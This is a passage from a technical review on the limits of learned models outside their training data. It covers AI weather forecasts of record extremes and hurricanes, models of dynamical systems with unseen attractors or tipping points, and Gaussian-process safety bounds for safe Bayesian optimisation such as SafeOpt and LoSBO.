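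The result again depends partly on the reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead, while the AI models did better at three and a half days. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. For station records, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. Every system completely missed a larger share of records at the stations, 50–52% for the AI models and 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

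Van Velthoven and colleagues also used weather from 2022 to test four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. They included cold and wind as well as heat, and took their records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score measures the error in the predicted probabilities at every level beyond the record, so it reflects both the chance of a new record and its size. They then raised the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. The table shows the range of the four models' improvements over the physics-based ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth.

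| | At the record, 2 days ahead | Two deviations beyond it, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 2–10% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 9–17% |

For wind records two days ahead, the three larger models were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. For winds two deviations beyond the record, forecast ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were each about 5% worse than the ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage. WeatherNext 2 also gave these extreme winds a probability about five times their actual frequency.

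At the highest heat threshold, the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble gave heat records more than eight times the probability that their frequency in ERA5 justified. The AI models' growing advantage for extreme heat therefore does not mean that they predicted the hottest days increasingly well. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. On these, WeatherNext 2's full temperature distribution was 18% less accurate than the physics-based ensemble's. For extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI models did better on the records that occurred.

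Wessel and colleagues found that the same physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, although they used a different reference and a lower threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds from ERA5 may penalise a model with a slightly different climate, which could explain part of the AI models' advantage.

### Local records and new states of the atmosphere

A temperature of 40°C is a record in London but ordinary in hotter parts of the world, and a global model is trained on data from all of them. A temperature that breaks a local record may therefore still appear elsewhere in the training data. Conversely, an atmospheric state can be absent from the training data without breaking any record, if it combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way.

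| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, no strong storms anywhere | A kind of storm absent from all the training data | FourCastNet failed to predict the intensification |
| Sun and colleagues, no strong storms in one ocean | A kind of storm absent from one region | Partial success |
| Zhang and colleagues | A local record, forecast as a single value | Larger errors than HRES, though for temperature this depends on the reference |
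| Wessel and colleagues | A local heat record, forecast as a probability | Better than the physics-based ensemble, except on some tests against ERA5 |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | A local heat, cold or wind record, forecast as a probability | Mostly better for heat and cold, mixed for wind |

Zhang and colleagues count any value beyond its local range as out of distribution. The success across oceans suggests this definition is too broad for a global model, though it is reasonable for a model of a single place. Some of the records may not have been new locally either. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2's training data for the 2022 forecasts ran through 2021, but Wessel and colleagues defined records against data from 1979 to 2017. The model could therefore have trained on similar temperatures from a heatwave in the same place between 2018 and 2021. Van Velthoven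 and colleagues avoid this problem by using a longer baseline.

The good results on record heat are therefore compatible with FourCastNet's failure on unseen storms. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and that it remains open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rainfall beyond the historical record. Nor does a well-calibrated probability provide an error bound for such an event. Calibration means that events given a 16% chance happen about 16% of the time across many forecasts, and those forecasts may include nothing like the next storm. (Theoretical limits on extrapolation also apply, especially to systems with several long-run behaviours.)

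### The 2026 hurricane season

In day-to-day hurricane forecasting in 2026 (through 6 September), Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. The hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that its errors five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

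When Hurricane Isaias approached the US Gulf coast in October, the physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and it came closest to the actual location at Destin, Florida, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so most of the season's evidence about hurricanes comes from the Pacific.

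Good track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because tracks depend mainly on large-scale winds that are common in the training data. FourCastNet predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms well even when its training data contained no strong storms. Intensity is a harder test, and DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official intensity forecasts. ECMWF's AI model had predicted intensity less accurately than a simple average of past storms. In August, ECMWF added a statistical correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms, but it applied the correction only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble.

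ERA5 understates the intensity of the strongest storms, partly because its grid is too coarse to resolve their centres. Even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore predict these storms to be too weak. Sun and colleagues found only 20 storms in six years that met their Category 5 threshold in ERA5, although an average of five to seven Category 5 storms occur each year.

A storm like Hurricane Polo, in the eastern Pacific, would test these limits. Its winds rose from 45–50 to 160 miles per hour in about a day in September, according to WPLG's *Polo undergoes extreme rapid intensification over the eastern Pacific* (2026). Its pressure eventually fell to 892 hPa, the second-lowest on record in that region after Hurricane Patricia in 2015, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The intensity comparison Lowry published ended two weeks before Polo's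 winds became extreme, and a season-long average would in any case provide little information about one such storm.

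## Systems with more than one long-run behaviour

Under the same conditions, some neurons can either rest, with a steady voltage across the cell membrane, or fire repeatedly, with the voltage rising and falling in a regular cycle. A resting neuron returns to rest after a small disturbance, but a large enough one starts it firing, and the firing continues after the disturbance ends.

Each long-run behaviour is an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches and then stays in. An attractor can be a single resting state, a repeating cycle, or chaotic motion, which stays within limits but never repeats. The starting states that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. Without noise or outside influence, a system never leaves the basin it starts in, so a record of a resting neuron contains no firing, however long it is. A model fitted to that record can correctly predict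 how small disturbances die away, but wrongly predict a return to rest after a disturbance that would set the real neuron firing.

One long record is much more informative when the system has only one long-run behaviour. *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory* (Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco, 2026) proves error bounds for models fitted to a single record of a noisy nonlinear system. It assumes that the influence of the starting state decays exponentially and that the system settles into one long-run distribution of states. The bounds are on the average error under that distribution. A noise-free neuron with two attractors has two such distributions, so the assumption fails. Noise may make the neuron switch between attractors occasionally, but the record must then be long enough to include the switches. If they happen once in 1,000 hours on average, a one-hour record has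 about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

### Measuring the cost of a missed basin

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, treat each basin as a separate domain and ask when data from some basins determine the motion in the others. Researchers had rarely tested this. Only three of the 59 papers the group surveyed on learning dynamics from data used systems with several attractors.

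Their main example is the Duffing system, which describes a damped weight with two resting positions:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

Here x is the position and y the velocity. The weight can rest at x = −3.16 or x = 3.16. It can also balance at x = 0, but the slightest push sends it to one side or the other.

The usual squared prediction error is a poor measure of success for such systems. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model soon departs from the true path if its starting state is slightly off. A small average error also does not guarantee that the model has the right attractors. Göring and colleagues therefore define two other errors.

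The statistical error compares the distributions of states that the system and the model produce over a long run from each starting state. It is the average distance the model's distribution would have to be moved to match the true one. In several dimensions, the calculation averages over many one-dimensional projections. If the weight comes to rest at x = 3.16 and the model predicts −3.16, the distance along x is 6.32.

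The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model reaches the wrong kind of attractor or one in the wrong place. To decide whether two attractors match, the researchers compare their positions and their Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which neighbouring paths separate or converge. Each exponent must have the same sign in both attractors, and in the experiments the largest had to be within 25% of its true value.

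They prove that if a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of its basin. A missed basin that fills 30% of the state space gives a topological error of about 0.3, provided the attractors are far enough apart. The two basins of the Duffing system are mirror images, so a model that always predicts the left resting position has an error of about 0.5. The errors don't depend on how dangerous the missed behaviour is, so a missed basin that fills 1% of the state space adds only about 0.01 to the topological error, even if it contains the one behaviour that would destroy the machine.

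### When one basin determines the others

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the chosen family that has no error on the observed basins also has no error on the unobserved ones. Whether a problem is strictly learnable therefore depends on the family.

Suppose the engineer knows that the equations are a sum of functions from a known library, such as powers of x and y, and only the coefficients are unknown. Because the coefficients are the same in every basin, a single path from one basin determines the motion everywhere, unless the path satisfies an equation made from the library functions. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, x² + y² − 1 is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to the model leaves the fit to the recorded path unchanged but changes the predictions elsewhere. The operator who always applied u = −0.7x created the same ambiguity in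 a linear system. The engineer can detect the ambiguity by building a data matrix from the library functions and checking whether its smallest eigenvalue is zero. If it is, the engineer needs a different path or a smaller library.

A black-box model has no such list of functions, so the researchers consider all rules of motion with continuous first derivatives. They assume the data cover the observed basin completely and without noise. Under one mild condition, that the motion in the unseen basin does not carry every region into every other, they prove that infinitely many models have no error on the observed basin and an error above some fixed positive amount on the unseen one.

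The proof constructs these models by changing the true motion in a small region of the unseen basin, away from its attractor. It replaces the motion there with motion towards a chosen point and blends the two smoothly at the region's edge. The resulting model is still exact throughout the observed basin, but it has a false attractor in the unseen one. Each choice of point gives a different model.

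This result holds for any loss function, so data from one basin cannot rule out the models that fail. It does not establish whether training will pick one of them.

### What the trained models did

Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of black-box model, 50 times each, on four paths from one basin. One was a reservoir computer, a network with random, fixed internal connections in which training sets only the output weights. Another was a neural ODE, a network that gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. The third was a recurrent network made of piecewise-linear functions. The second test system, a relative of the Lorenz equations for convection in the atmosphere, has two chaotic attractors.

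| Method, trained on one basin | Duffing system | System with two chaotic attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir computer | Failed in the other basin | Failed in the other basin |
| Neural ODE | Failed in the other basin | Failed, and many rollouts diverged |
| Piecewise-linear recurrent network | Failed in the other basin | Failed in the other basin |
| SINDy with the right library | Found both attractors | Found both attractors |
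| SINDy without the cubic term | Correct only locally | Not applicable |

The networks were flexible enough to represent both basins. Training them on data from both reduced their statistical errors on the Duffing system to between 0.0014 and 0.0027, but adding more data from a single basin made no difference.

The failure without the cubic term is easy to reproduce by hand. Let s be the distance to the right of the left resting position. The true force, leaving out damping, is

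−2s + 0.95s² − 0.1s³

The cubic term is tiny near s = 0, so the first two terms fit small movements well. Without the cubic term, however, the force changes sign at s = 2.1 and then pushes the weight to the right increasingly hard as s grows. The true force changes sign at 3.16, where the weight balances, and again at 6.32, the second resting position. A very large library is also risky, because the data may not determine all the coefficients.

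Göring and colleagues also investigated why training so rarely finds a model that works in both basins. Part of the reason is that their recurrent networks began with a single resting state when given the small random weights that engineers normally use. Larger initial weights produced more complicated behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train.

Further training can also make a correct model wrong. The researchers continued training 20 networks that had learned both Duffing basins, using data from only one basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, while the error in the other rose about 20-fold. Without the second basin's data, the average number of directions in which the weights could move without changing the loss rose from about 182 to 311, so the training data did much less to keep the weights at the correct solution. The correct solutions also lay in narrower valleys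 of the loss than the incorrect ones, and the usual training methods tend to miss narrow valleys.

### A network that found an unseen attractor

Reservoir computers can sometimes do better. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, trained one on ten paths from the left basin of the same Duffing system, then gave it the first ten observations of each new path and let it predict the rest. It predicted a second resting position at about the right point and was usually correct about which of the two the weight would reach. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between the basins.

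The network's accuracy depended on how widely the starting points of the training paths were spread. When they covered the part of the basin within 10 units of the centre in both position and velocity, the network did about as well as one trained on both basins. When they covered only the part within 4 units, it missed the second resting position and predicted a false one near x = 1.11.

The likely reason, judging from the equations, is that a weight released from x = 10 has far more energy than it needs to cross the hump at x = 0, so it swings across both sides several times before friction traps it. A path that ends on the left can therefore circle the right resting position on the way. A weight released from x = −4 is already trapped on the left and never reaches the right side. The second basin was "unseen" only in that no training path began or ended there. When the starting points covered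 a wide enough range, the training paths surrounded it.

This may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier experiment. Göring and colleagues tested starting states over an area of 40 square units, smaller than the 64-unit square on which Norton and colleagues' network failed. If their training paths started in the same area, those paths would have contained few wide swings. Göring and colleagues also gave their reservoir computer only one observation before each prediction, instead of ten.

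Norton and colleagues also tested a harder system, a pendulum that swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. Its basins are so finely interwoven that a tiny error can change which magnet it stops over. A larger reservoir computer, trained on 100 paths that all ended at one magnet, predicted the right magnet 67% of the time. Choosing the magnet nearest to the last observation was right 47% of the time. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at a place with no magnet, but for one of the unseen magnets, the reservoir computer predicted that the pendulum would circle in a small loop instead of coming to rest.

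These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows for some training methods to select a model that works. Norton and colleagues agree that motion in one region does not determine motion in another without some further bias. They suggest that their method favours simple solutions because it keeps the output weights small, and that such solutions happen to suit these systems. All the attractors in their tests were resting states. A neuron that can either rest or fire in a repeating cycle would be a harder test, because its firing need not resemble its resting state.

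### Past a tipping point

The set of attractors can itself change. The Selkov equations describe how a chemical reaction in cells that breaks down sugar can oscillate:

dx/dt = −x + ay + x²y

dy/dt = b − ay − x²y

The parameter b is a constant inflow. With a = 0.1, the system oscillates when b is between about 0.42 and 0.79, and comes to rest when b is outside that range. A value at which the long-run behaviour changes in this way is called a tipping point. Records made with b above 0.8 contain no sustained oscillation, wherever they start.

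Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study networks that learn a whole family of systems at once. Each network weight has the form

weight = shared value + l × shared slope

where l is a number, called a feature, that the network learns separately for each setting of the parameter. Earlier work had found that l often follows the true parameter closely, sometimes in a straight line. One might therefore expect to predict a new regime simply by extending l, but in practice these networks still needed data from the new regime. Trede and colleagues trace this to three differences between the networks and typical physical systems.

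A physical parameter usually acts on one or two mechanisms. In the Lorenz equations, the heating parameter ρ appears in only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each variable's rate of change depends on each variable. In the network, the parameter l can alter every entry. Training may leave small false dependences on l that do little harm within the training range. Outside that range, their effect on the Jacobian grows in proportion to l and can create false tipping points. The remedy is a penalty that pushes most of the slopes of these dependences to zero, together with a limit on how many independent patterns the slopes can form.

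In the Selkov equations, the parameter b moves the resting state but does not appear in the formula for the Jacobian, which describes how disturbances grow or shrink. A network with one feature cannot move its resting state without also changing the weights that affect its Jacobian. Trede and colleagues prove that if the true resting state's position and Jacobian grow at different rates as the parameter increases, such a network cannot keep matching both. Their solution, feature splitting, uses one feature for the weights that affect the Jacobian and another for those that only shift the motion. Giving the network two general-purpose features did not have the same effect.

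**Steps in time.** A parameter that enters the continuous equations in a straight line enters a step-by-step model in a curve. For dx/dt = −px, the state after a step of length h is e^(−ph) times its previous value, which is approximately

1 − ph + (ph)²/2

A model that is linear in p omits the squared term. Neural ODEs avoid this problem because they learn the continuous equations.

For step-by-step models, Trede and colleagues turn the missing term into a limit on extrapolation. If the learned Jacobian is J₀ + lJ₁ and I is the identity matrix, they accept only values of l for which

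‖½(J₀ − I + lJ₁)²‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. In the example, this means (ph)²/2 ≤ ε. With h = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, p can be at most 1. There the linear factor is 0.900 and the true one 0.905. At p = 3 they are 0.700 and 0.741.

This limit is a useful warning but not a complete error bound. It covers only the largest part of one kind of error in a single step, and it assumes the network has learned J₀ and J₁ correctly. A network that has learned a false dependence on the parameter could satisfy the limit and still predict the wrong attractor.

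### Predictions without retraining

For the Selkov system, Trede and colleagues trained on values of b from 0.8 to 1.1 and tested on values down to 0.3. They used short records of the system approaching rest, because a record of the resting state alone would not show how the system responds to disturbances. The networks with feature splitting predicted both the start of the oscillation and the return to rest at lower b. Adding the penalty did not consistently improve the predictions further.

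In the Lorenz system, the penalty mattered most. The training values of ρ ran from 5 to 22.5, where the system settles into one of two resting states. The test values went up to 35, well into the chaotic range that begins at about 24. Networks with the penalty reproduced the chaos, whereas a recurrent network without it predicted a resting state at ρ = 29. Feature splitting alone was not enough, but combining it with the penalty gave the smallest errors.

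The networks received no data from the new regimes, but a forecaster still has to know the new parameter value. To find the corresponding l, Trede and colleagues fit three kinds of curve to the training values and keep the one that best predicts those held out. The limit that Aguilar and colleagues proved for any test inside the training range applies to this check. The two test systems are also favourable cases, because they are noise-free simulations with two or three variables and the parameter enters their equations linearly. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that in other systems the parameter may not enter linearly, or may act on more than a few mechanisms.

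### Models pretrained on many systems

Another way to supply the missing knowledge is to train one model on many different systems. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a model trained on about 600,000 simulated records of 34 cyclic and chaotic systems. Given a context, which is a short record of a new system, DynaMix predicts that system's long-run behaviour without further training. On 54 new systems, it reproduced the long-run behaviour better than several general-purpose forecasting models.

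Many of those models settled into a resting state or repeated the context. For the chaotic Lorenz system, the true rate at which neighbouring paths separate is 0.87. The rate was 0.96 in DynaMix's predictions but only 0.02 in those of Chronos, a much larger model, because Chronos was copying a pattern in a loop.

DynaMix also made good predictions for the oscillating Selkov system from starting states outside the context. But those states led to the same cycle that the context showed, so this tests extrapolation only within one basin, not to another. Performance fell when Hemmer and Durstewitz trained DynaMix only on Lorenz-type systems instead of a more varied set. Similarly, FourCastNet had not learned how tropical cyclones intensify from storms outside the tropics. Hemmer and Durstewitz list tipping points among the severe difficulties that remain.

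A later simplification makes it clearer what such a model may be doing. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced DynaMix step by step to a formula with two adjustable numbers, which was still competitive with far larger models. If the formula has to reproduce the context exactly, only one number, α, remains:

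z(t+1) = c(s+1) + α[z(t) − c(s)]

Here z(t) is the current state, c(s) is the nearest point in the context, and c(s+1) is the point that followed it. When α = 0, the formula copies the context. When α is between −1 and 1, paths converge on the context. Chaos requires a value outside that range.

For the Duffing system, the formula shows how little can be learned about one basin from a context in another. Suppose the context records the weight at rest at −3.16, but the real weight is at rest at 3.16. With α = 0.9, the gap of 6.32 between the forecast and the context's resting position shrinks by a tenth at each step. After 50 steps, the forecast is within 0.04 of the wrong resting position. DynaMix has more parameters and may do better. But this simple rule can be competitive on the standard tests, so good scores there are weak evidence that a pretrained model can find an attractor missing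 from its context.

The successes therefore depend on structure that the theorem for black-box models leaves out: a correct library, training that favours simple solutions, a parameter with few effects, or experience of similar systems. Any of these can be wrong for a particular system, and none of these studies bounds the error in an unseen basin. Measurements from that basin are more reliable. In the Duffing experiments, networks failed however much data they had from one basin, but the same networks improved quickly once they had some from both. To collect such data, engineers must know that the second basin exists and be able to enter it safely, which may be impossible if the behaviour there is what they want to avoid.

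## Enlarging a safe region with Gaussian process bounds

An engineer tuning a drone's controller may know one group of settings that keeps the drone in the air, but have no model that reliably predicts which others would. Safe exploration is the problem of collecting data on other settings without causing a crash. The engineer works outwards from the known safe settings, using each measurement to decide what to try next.

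The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 and which researchers have since used to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. An unknown function f gives a score for each setting x, and a setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

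1. Start with a set of settings known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far, and calculate a lower and an upper limit on f at every setting.
3. Add every setting whose worst case is still safe, meaning that its lower limit is at least h.
4. Among the safe settings, find those that might have the best score and those that might enlarge the safe set if tested. Test the one with the widest gap between its limits.
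5. Refit the model with the new measurement and return to step 2.

In the original version, step 3 also uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the limits from settings already in the safe set to their neighbours. Some popular later versions rely on the Gaussian process alone. The same kind of limit applies to a dynamics model if f is an unknown term in the equation for the next state and x is the current state.

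SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best one overall. If a wide band of dangerous settings separates two safe regions, the algorithm stays in the one where it started.

### Uncertainty near and far from a measurement

A Gaussian process treats the values of f at different points as correlated random variables. The assumed correlation comes from a kernel, k(x, x′), which measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

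k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the points, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. Before any measurements, the model predicts zero everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. After measurements y at several points, the prediction and its variance at x are

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

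where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the measured points, K contains the similarities among the measured points, and λ is the variance of the noise. The measured values y do not appear in the formula for the variance. With the kernel's settings fixed, a surprising measurement therefore changes the prediction but leaves the stated uncertainty as it was.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and an engineer makes one noiseless measurement, which gives a score of 1. At distance d from the measurement, the mean is then k and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²). The last column shows the worst case, defined as two standard deviations below the mean.

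| Distance in length scales | Mean | Deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

The safe set now extends 0.47 length scales on either side of the measurement. Three length scales away, the measurement barely changes the mean and standard deviation, so the bound there comes almost entirely from the prior assumption.

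More measurements in the same place do not help much. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, limit the variance at a point by counting the measurements near it. If n measurements lie within a distance r, then for kernels like this one

variance ≤ 1 − k(r)² / (1 + λ/n)

Ten readings within a tenth of a length scale of a point, each with noise of 0.1, guarantee a standard deviation there of at most about 0.10. A million readings one length scale away guarantee only that it is at most 0.80, and it reaches 0.80 if all the readings are at a single location.

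### Two ways to justify the bound

The two deviations in the table were an arbitrary choice. A safety guarantee needs a multiplier β for which

|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ β × deviation(x)

holds at every x at once, and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − δ. A 95% interval at each point separately would not be enough, because the algorithm searches through many points and needs only one wrong limit to make an unsafe choice.

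One route assumes a known limit B on the function's norm in the kernel's space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The norm measures how much the function varies relative to what the kernel treats as normal. With this kernel, a single bump in the shape of k with height 1 has a norm of 1. The squared norms of bumps far apart add up, so a hundred of them give a norm of 10, even though the function never rises much above 1. From a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, Fiedler and colleagues derive a multiplier that a computer can evaluate directly:

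β = B + (R/√λ) × √[ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)]

R measures the size of the noise, and the determinant grows with more measurements. With B = 2, one reading with noise of 0.1, and 99% confidence, β is about 5.7. If the reading in the earlier example had this much noise, the safe set would extend only 0.14 length scales, compared with 0.46 for a multiplier of 2.

The other route assumes that f is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process and has a known Lipschitz constant. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, lay a fine grid over the states. At each grid point the error is Gaussian, so they can limit the probability of a large error anywhere on the grid by adding up the probabilities for all M points. The Lipschitz constants of the function and the model then limit how much the error can change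 between grid points. The result is

|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) × deviation(x) + γ

where γ is the allowance for the gaps. A finer grid makes γ smaller, and because M appears inside a logarithm, the multiplier grows slowly. In their two-dimensional test, with a grid spacing of 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01, the multiplier comes to about 9.6.

Lederer and colleagues also simulated a two-joint robot arm, using a model trained on 81 points with joint angles and velocities between −1 and 1. They used the bound to calculate a region around the desired path that the arm would not leave once it had settled. A stronger feedback controller makes this region smaller because it corrects more of the model's error. They acknowledge that the bounds in their two-dimensional test were rather conservative.

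A 99% probability means different things in the two routes. With a norm limit, the function is fixed and only the noise is random, so the 99% refers to repeated experiments on the same system. If f is a random draw, the 99% also covers the range of systems that are plausible under the prior, and it gives little assurance about a system that is very unlikely under the prior. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues regard the second route as unsuitable for SafeOpt. Lederer and colleagues object to the first because it covers a small class of functions, which shrinks as the kernel becomes smoother, and depends on constants that are hard to calculate or verify.

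### When the kernel's settings are unknown

Both routes assume the engineer has the right kernel, including its length scale. If the engineer in the example with one measurement assumes a length scale twice the true one, the safe set extends 0.94 true length scales instead of 0.47, and the worst case at its edge, computed with the correct kernel, is −0.90.

Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the recorded data most probable. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) explain that when data are few, long and short length scales may fit almost equally well. If engineers choose a long one, the uncertainty grows too slowly away from the data. Capone and colleagues instead find a range that probably contains the true length scale and use the shortest one in it to calculate the uncertainty.

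They compared this robust bound with the bounds from an ordinary Gaussian process and from one that averages over many possible settings. The table shows the share of test points outside each bound for two of their datasets, the second from a robot arm.

| Dataset and number of training points | Ordinary | Averaged | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
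| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not tested | 1% |

The robust bound did best throughout, but it was not safe because it missed 35% of the test points. All the bounds extended √2 standard deviations from the mean, a multiplier that the theory does not support. Bounds of this width would miss about 16% of points even if the errors followed the predicted normal distribution. Noise in the test measurements may account for some of the other misses.

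The theoretical version of the robust bound includes a factor equal to the square root of the product, over all inputs, of the longest length scale divided by the shortest. The robot arm data have 21 inputs, so if the longest length scale were twice the shortest for each input, the factor would be about 1,450. Capone and colleagues set it to 1 because their experiments suggested that the bound holds without it for the squared-exponential kernel.

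### Multipliers chosen by habit

SafeOpt's users have made a similar compromise, giving up the guarantee by setting the multiplier β to 2, 3 or 4 in published implementations. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid value.

A test of whether this matters in practice used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. The Gaussian process had the correct length scale. With β = 2, the function went outside its bounds somewhere for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 measurement sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so the bounds must have failed almost every time for some functions and hardly ever for others. Repeating the experiment on one system would therefore provide little evidence about whether the multiplier suits another.

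They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, again with β = 2, and it tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. Real-β-SafeOpt, their version with a valid multiplier, kept its guarantee and performed well, but it requires the norm limit B.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers have no reliable way to supply this limit. An engineer may know how large a quantity can get or how fast it can change, but nobody can currently turn that knowledge into a limit on the norm. The example of the hundred bumps suggests that this is because the norm depends on the whole function, including the unmeasured parts, and a function with modest values can have a very large norm.

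The norm limit affects the algorithm's choices as well as its theory. In the noiseless example, a limit of 2 justifies a multiplier of 2 and a safe set that extends 0.47 length scales. But a function with a norm of 3 can match the measurement exactly and still have a score of −0.37 at the edge of that set. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, an invalid norm limit led to significant safety violations.

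### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test. To decide what is safe, it uses only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. After a reading y, a setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

Suppose the true score is 1 − x, so settings beyond x = 1 are unsafe. The engineer knows only that L is at most 2, and begins at x = 0 with noiseless readings. After the first reading, everything up to 0.5 is known to be safe. A reading at 0.5 extends this to 0.75, and one at 0.75 extends it to 0.875, so the safe set approaches the true boundary without crossing it. If the noise can be up to 0.1 either way, a reading may be 0.1 too low and the rule subtracts another 0.1, so in the worst case exploration stops at x = 0.8.

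In LoSBO, β affects only how efficiently the algorithm searches, so engineers can tune it without compromising safety. In simulations on several classes of function, LoSBO also found better settings than existing safe methods. It has to check a grid of settings, so it becomes impractical when there are many parameters to tune. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB replaces the grid with a local search.

A Lipschitz constant that is too small is as dangerous as a norm limit that is too small, but the constant has the advantage that engineers can often derive it from physics or a detailed simulator, as with the pendulum's limit of 2 per radian. Some robot planners apply a similar limit to a neural network's error. Estimating the constant from measurements on the system would not be safe, because engineers would need to know which measurements were safe before taking them. Fiedler and colleagues leave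 engineers to judge in each case whether the two assumptions hold.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

Researchers have also tried to make the norm-based bounds tighter. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the error due to missing data from the error due to noise. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, so the noise contributes the same weighted sum of the individual noise terms. Their bound has the form

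|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ B × (deviation due to missing data) + (limit on the weighted noise)

The second part can use whatever the engineer knows about the noise, which may be bounded, roughly Gaussian, heavier-tailed or correlated between readings. Far from the data, the weights are almost zero and the bound falls to little more than B times the prior deviation. With B = 2 and a prior deviation of 1, the bound is about 2, while the older formula gives 5.7 after one noisy reading.

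They tested the bounds on a simulated system with one state:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) − 1 + f(x(t))

The controller had to keep the next state above 0.05x(t) without being given f. The researchers checked at 1,000 test states whether it could find an input that satisfied this limit even in the worst case. With chi-squared noise and 1,000 measurements, it found one at 71.6% of the states. It never found one with an older bound for heavy-tailed noise or with the new bound that assumes only a limit on the noise's variance.

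This is the share of states where the controller could certify an input, not the share where it was safe. The certificates also depend on the norm limit, which the researchers set to 1. Their function is f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x), whose peaks and troughs are about 0.31 apart. At that distance, the kernel they used is practically zero, so the squared heights add up as they did for separate bumps. The heights are about 0.98, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.31 on each side of zero, which gives a norm of at least 2. The limit of 1 is therefore too low, and the theorem does not cover the experiment. The comparison still shows that the new bound is much narrower than the old one. The experiment also shows that a norm limit can easily be wrong, even when the people choosing it know the function exactly.

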